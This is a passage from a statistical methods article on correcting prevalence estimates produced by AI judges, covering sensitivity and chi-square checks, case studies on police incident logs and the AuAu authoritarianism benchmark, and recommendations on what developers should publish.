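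The third check is to add one imaginary case to each important cell and repeat the correction. The table shows the resulting change in the estimated share of hate, in percentage points, for inversion with the 650 labelled outputs used earlier and for predictive values with 400 random labels.

| Truth of the extra case | Verdict | Matrix inversion | Predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Hate | −0.47 | −0.11 |
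| Benign | Harassment | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Harassment | Hate | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Hate | Benign | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| Hate | Harassment | +0.06 | +0.20 |

The two methods depend on different cells. Under inversion, one more benign output with the verdict "hate" would lower the estimate from 3.0 to 2.5%. Under the predictive-value method, one more missed case among the benign verdicts would raise the estimate to about 3.25%. Experts should recheck the outputs in such cells, since one wrong reference label there has the same effect.

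The last check compares the verdicts in the validation sample with those in the judged outputs. If n(a) is the number of labelled outputs with verdict a, n the size of the sample and q(a) the raw share, one calculates

χ² = Σ_a [n(a) − n q(a)]² / [n q(a)]

and compares it with the chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This version assumes that the judged outputs far outnumber the labelled ones. With four categories, a value above 7.8 occurs by chance in 5% of samples. Suppose developers apply 400 random labels from the first model, with typical verdict counts, to the second model, which produces 12% hate. The formula gives 19.1, which would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The test does not work for a sample drawn by verdict or by true category, because the developers chose its composition. If several expected counts are below five, it is better to merge rare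 verdicts for the test.

Running both correction methods and comparing the results may look like a further check, but it repeats the last one. Both start from the experts' shares and adjust for the gap between the two sets of verdict shares, so

inversion estimate − predictive-value estimate = (M⁻¹ − V)(q − q_v)

If the verdict shares agree exactly, the two estimates also agree, even if both are wrong. Otherwise, the difference between the estimates equals the gap between the verdict shares multiplied by a known matrix. Testing this difference with its full covariance gives the same chi-square value as testing the gap, except in special cases such as a perfect judge.

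### What the verdicts cannot reveal

A significant chi-square value does not show whether the mix of harms or the judge's error rates changed, and the value can stay low even when both change. Suppose hate rises from 3 to 6% of outputs, replacing benign ones, and much of it now uses coded language. The judge recognises only 30.5% of hate and labels 16% as harassment, 0.5% as self-harm and 53% as benign, while its other error rates stay the same. The raw shares then stay at 87.85, 5.70, 3.95 and 2.50%, and both methods still report 3% hate.

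No statistic calculated from verdict shares can detect this change, but new expert labels would reveal it quickly. Among 100 outputs with the verdict "benign", experts should now find three or four hateful ones, whereas the old rate predicts about one in 300. Regularly labelling a small sample of outputs judged benign is therefore a useful safeguard between full validations.

Checks that use labels can also give false reassurance. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, so shared error rates seemed acceptable. But inversion with shared rates put one model 8.9 percentage points behind the other, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6 points, although the models were almost equally accurate. Fiedler considers an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

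### Four vulnerabilities in UK police logs

Relins and Birks split 2,977 police incident logs into 3,850 segments and chose 250 of the segments for review. In 40 of these, the model had found no evidence of any of the four vulnerabilities in any run. About 25 per vulnerability had at least four "strong evidence" votes out of five, and the rest had uncertain labels.

Their correction ran for 10,000 rounds. Each round resampled the 250 segments and calculated how often segments with each model label had each corrected label. It then relabelled all 3,850 segments at those rates and gave each incident the strongest label among its segments. This is the predictive-value method, applied separately to each vulnerability.

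| Vulnerability | Raw share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The interval for homelessness is probably too narrow because of an empty cell. The reviewer agreed with all 171 "no evidence" labels, so every round used a miss rate of zero. But zero errors in 171 segments is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.7%. Applied to the 90% of incidents without evidence, that rate would add about 1.6 percentage points. The intervals also don't account for disagreement between reviewers, because one person reviewed everything, starting from the model's label.

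Grouping the segments by all four labels in a joint table, and weighting each group to its share of the collection, would have corrected a problem with the sampling. For mental ill health, the reviewer upgraded 5 of 131 "no evidence" labels, but 91 of those segments were in the sample because the model had flagged a different vulnerability. If missed signs of mental ill health are more common in such segments, the sample's error rate is higher than the whole collection's. That error rate accounts for up to 2.7 points of the corrected 22.9%.

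The joint table would also show how the vulnerabilities overlap. The reviewer rejected or downgraded 18 of 34 "strong evidence" labels for substance misuse, some because the model had confused alcohol with illegal drugs. Separate tables don't show how often such an error points to alcohol dependence. They also don't give the share of incidents with at least one vulnerability, which could be from 22.9 to 39.0%. The reviewer checked every segment for all four vulnerabilities, so the data for a joint table existed. Three possible labels for each of the four vulnerabilities make 81 combinations, so Relins and Birks would have had to merge most of them.

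### Authoritarian answers in the AuAu benchmark

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often 17 language models express authoritarian attitudes. In its most realistic test, each model responded to 1,000 prompts on political issues, and a fine-tuned judge decided whether each response endorsed aggression against outsiders, submission to authority or strict adherence to convention. The paper used the two-category formula to correct the share of responses with each of these three factors and the share with at least one. Its bootstrap resampled the prompts and the human-labelled responses together, so the intervals include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

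The judge detected 40% of aggressive responses, 62% of submissive ones and 33% of conventional ones, with false positive rates of 1% or less. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest share of responses with any factor, 7.7%, with an interval from 4.8 to 14.1%. The interval extends further above 7.7% than below it because the correction divides by the detection rate, so a low estimate of that rate raises the result sharply.

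For eight of the 17 models, the table gives aggression as 0.0% with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0%. The judge had apparently found no aggressive responses from these models, so no round could contain any. But if the true share were 0.75%, a judge that detects 40% of cases would still have a 5% chance of finding none among 1,000 responses. The 40% is very uncertain because only 23 of the 296 labelled responses were aggressive, and the researchers used four fifths of the labelled responses for training, which left about five aggressive ones for measuring the rate.

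Correcting each factor separately also produced impossible combinations. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the corrected share of submissive responses is 2.4%, but the share with any factor is 2.2%. For one version of Olmo 3 7B, the three factors add up to 0.3%, but the share with any factor is 1.2%. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain both cases, but a joint correction would have prevented them by assigning every response to exactly one combination of factors. The full matrix for three factors has 56 error rates, which is too many to estimate from 296 labels. A matrix with three categories (submission, another factor without submission, and none) would have only six.

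In another test, the models gave open answers to questionnaire statements, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three judges agreed. Together, the judges detected 38% of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, so the correction multiplied every difference in the raw shares by almost three. GigaChat's corrected average was 79%, with an interval from 52 to 100%. The upper limit of exactly 100% suggests that the raw share exceeded the estimated detection rate in some rounds, which is the warning sign in the first check.

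### What to publish

Readers can repeat the correction and the checks if developers publish:

- the full table of counts by verdict and reference label, including the zeros;
- how the developers chose the labelled outputs, with the weights, the dates and the AI system that produced them;
- the judge's exact version, its prompt and settings, and how many times it read each output;
- the raw and the corrected shares, with the method, any constraints and any pseudo-counts;
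- the covariance matrix of the corrected shares, or the saved bootstrap rounds.

Fiedler also asks authors to state which kinds of randomness their intervals include: the choice of labelled outputs, the choice of test items, or repeated runs of the judge.

Developers can publish the counts without the outputs, which may be harmful or private. The verbal autopsy software of Pramanik and colleagues similarly works without the records of individual deaths. Including zeros matters because readers otherwise can't tell whether a combination never occurred or the developers left it out.

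Readers need the covariance to calculate the standard error of combined categories. Without it, someone who adds the predictive-value estimates for harassment and hate from 400 random labels would put the standard error of the total at 1.12 points instead of 0.86. The saved rounds are even more useful for rare harms, whose estimates may be too skewed for a standard error to describe.
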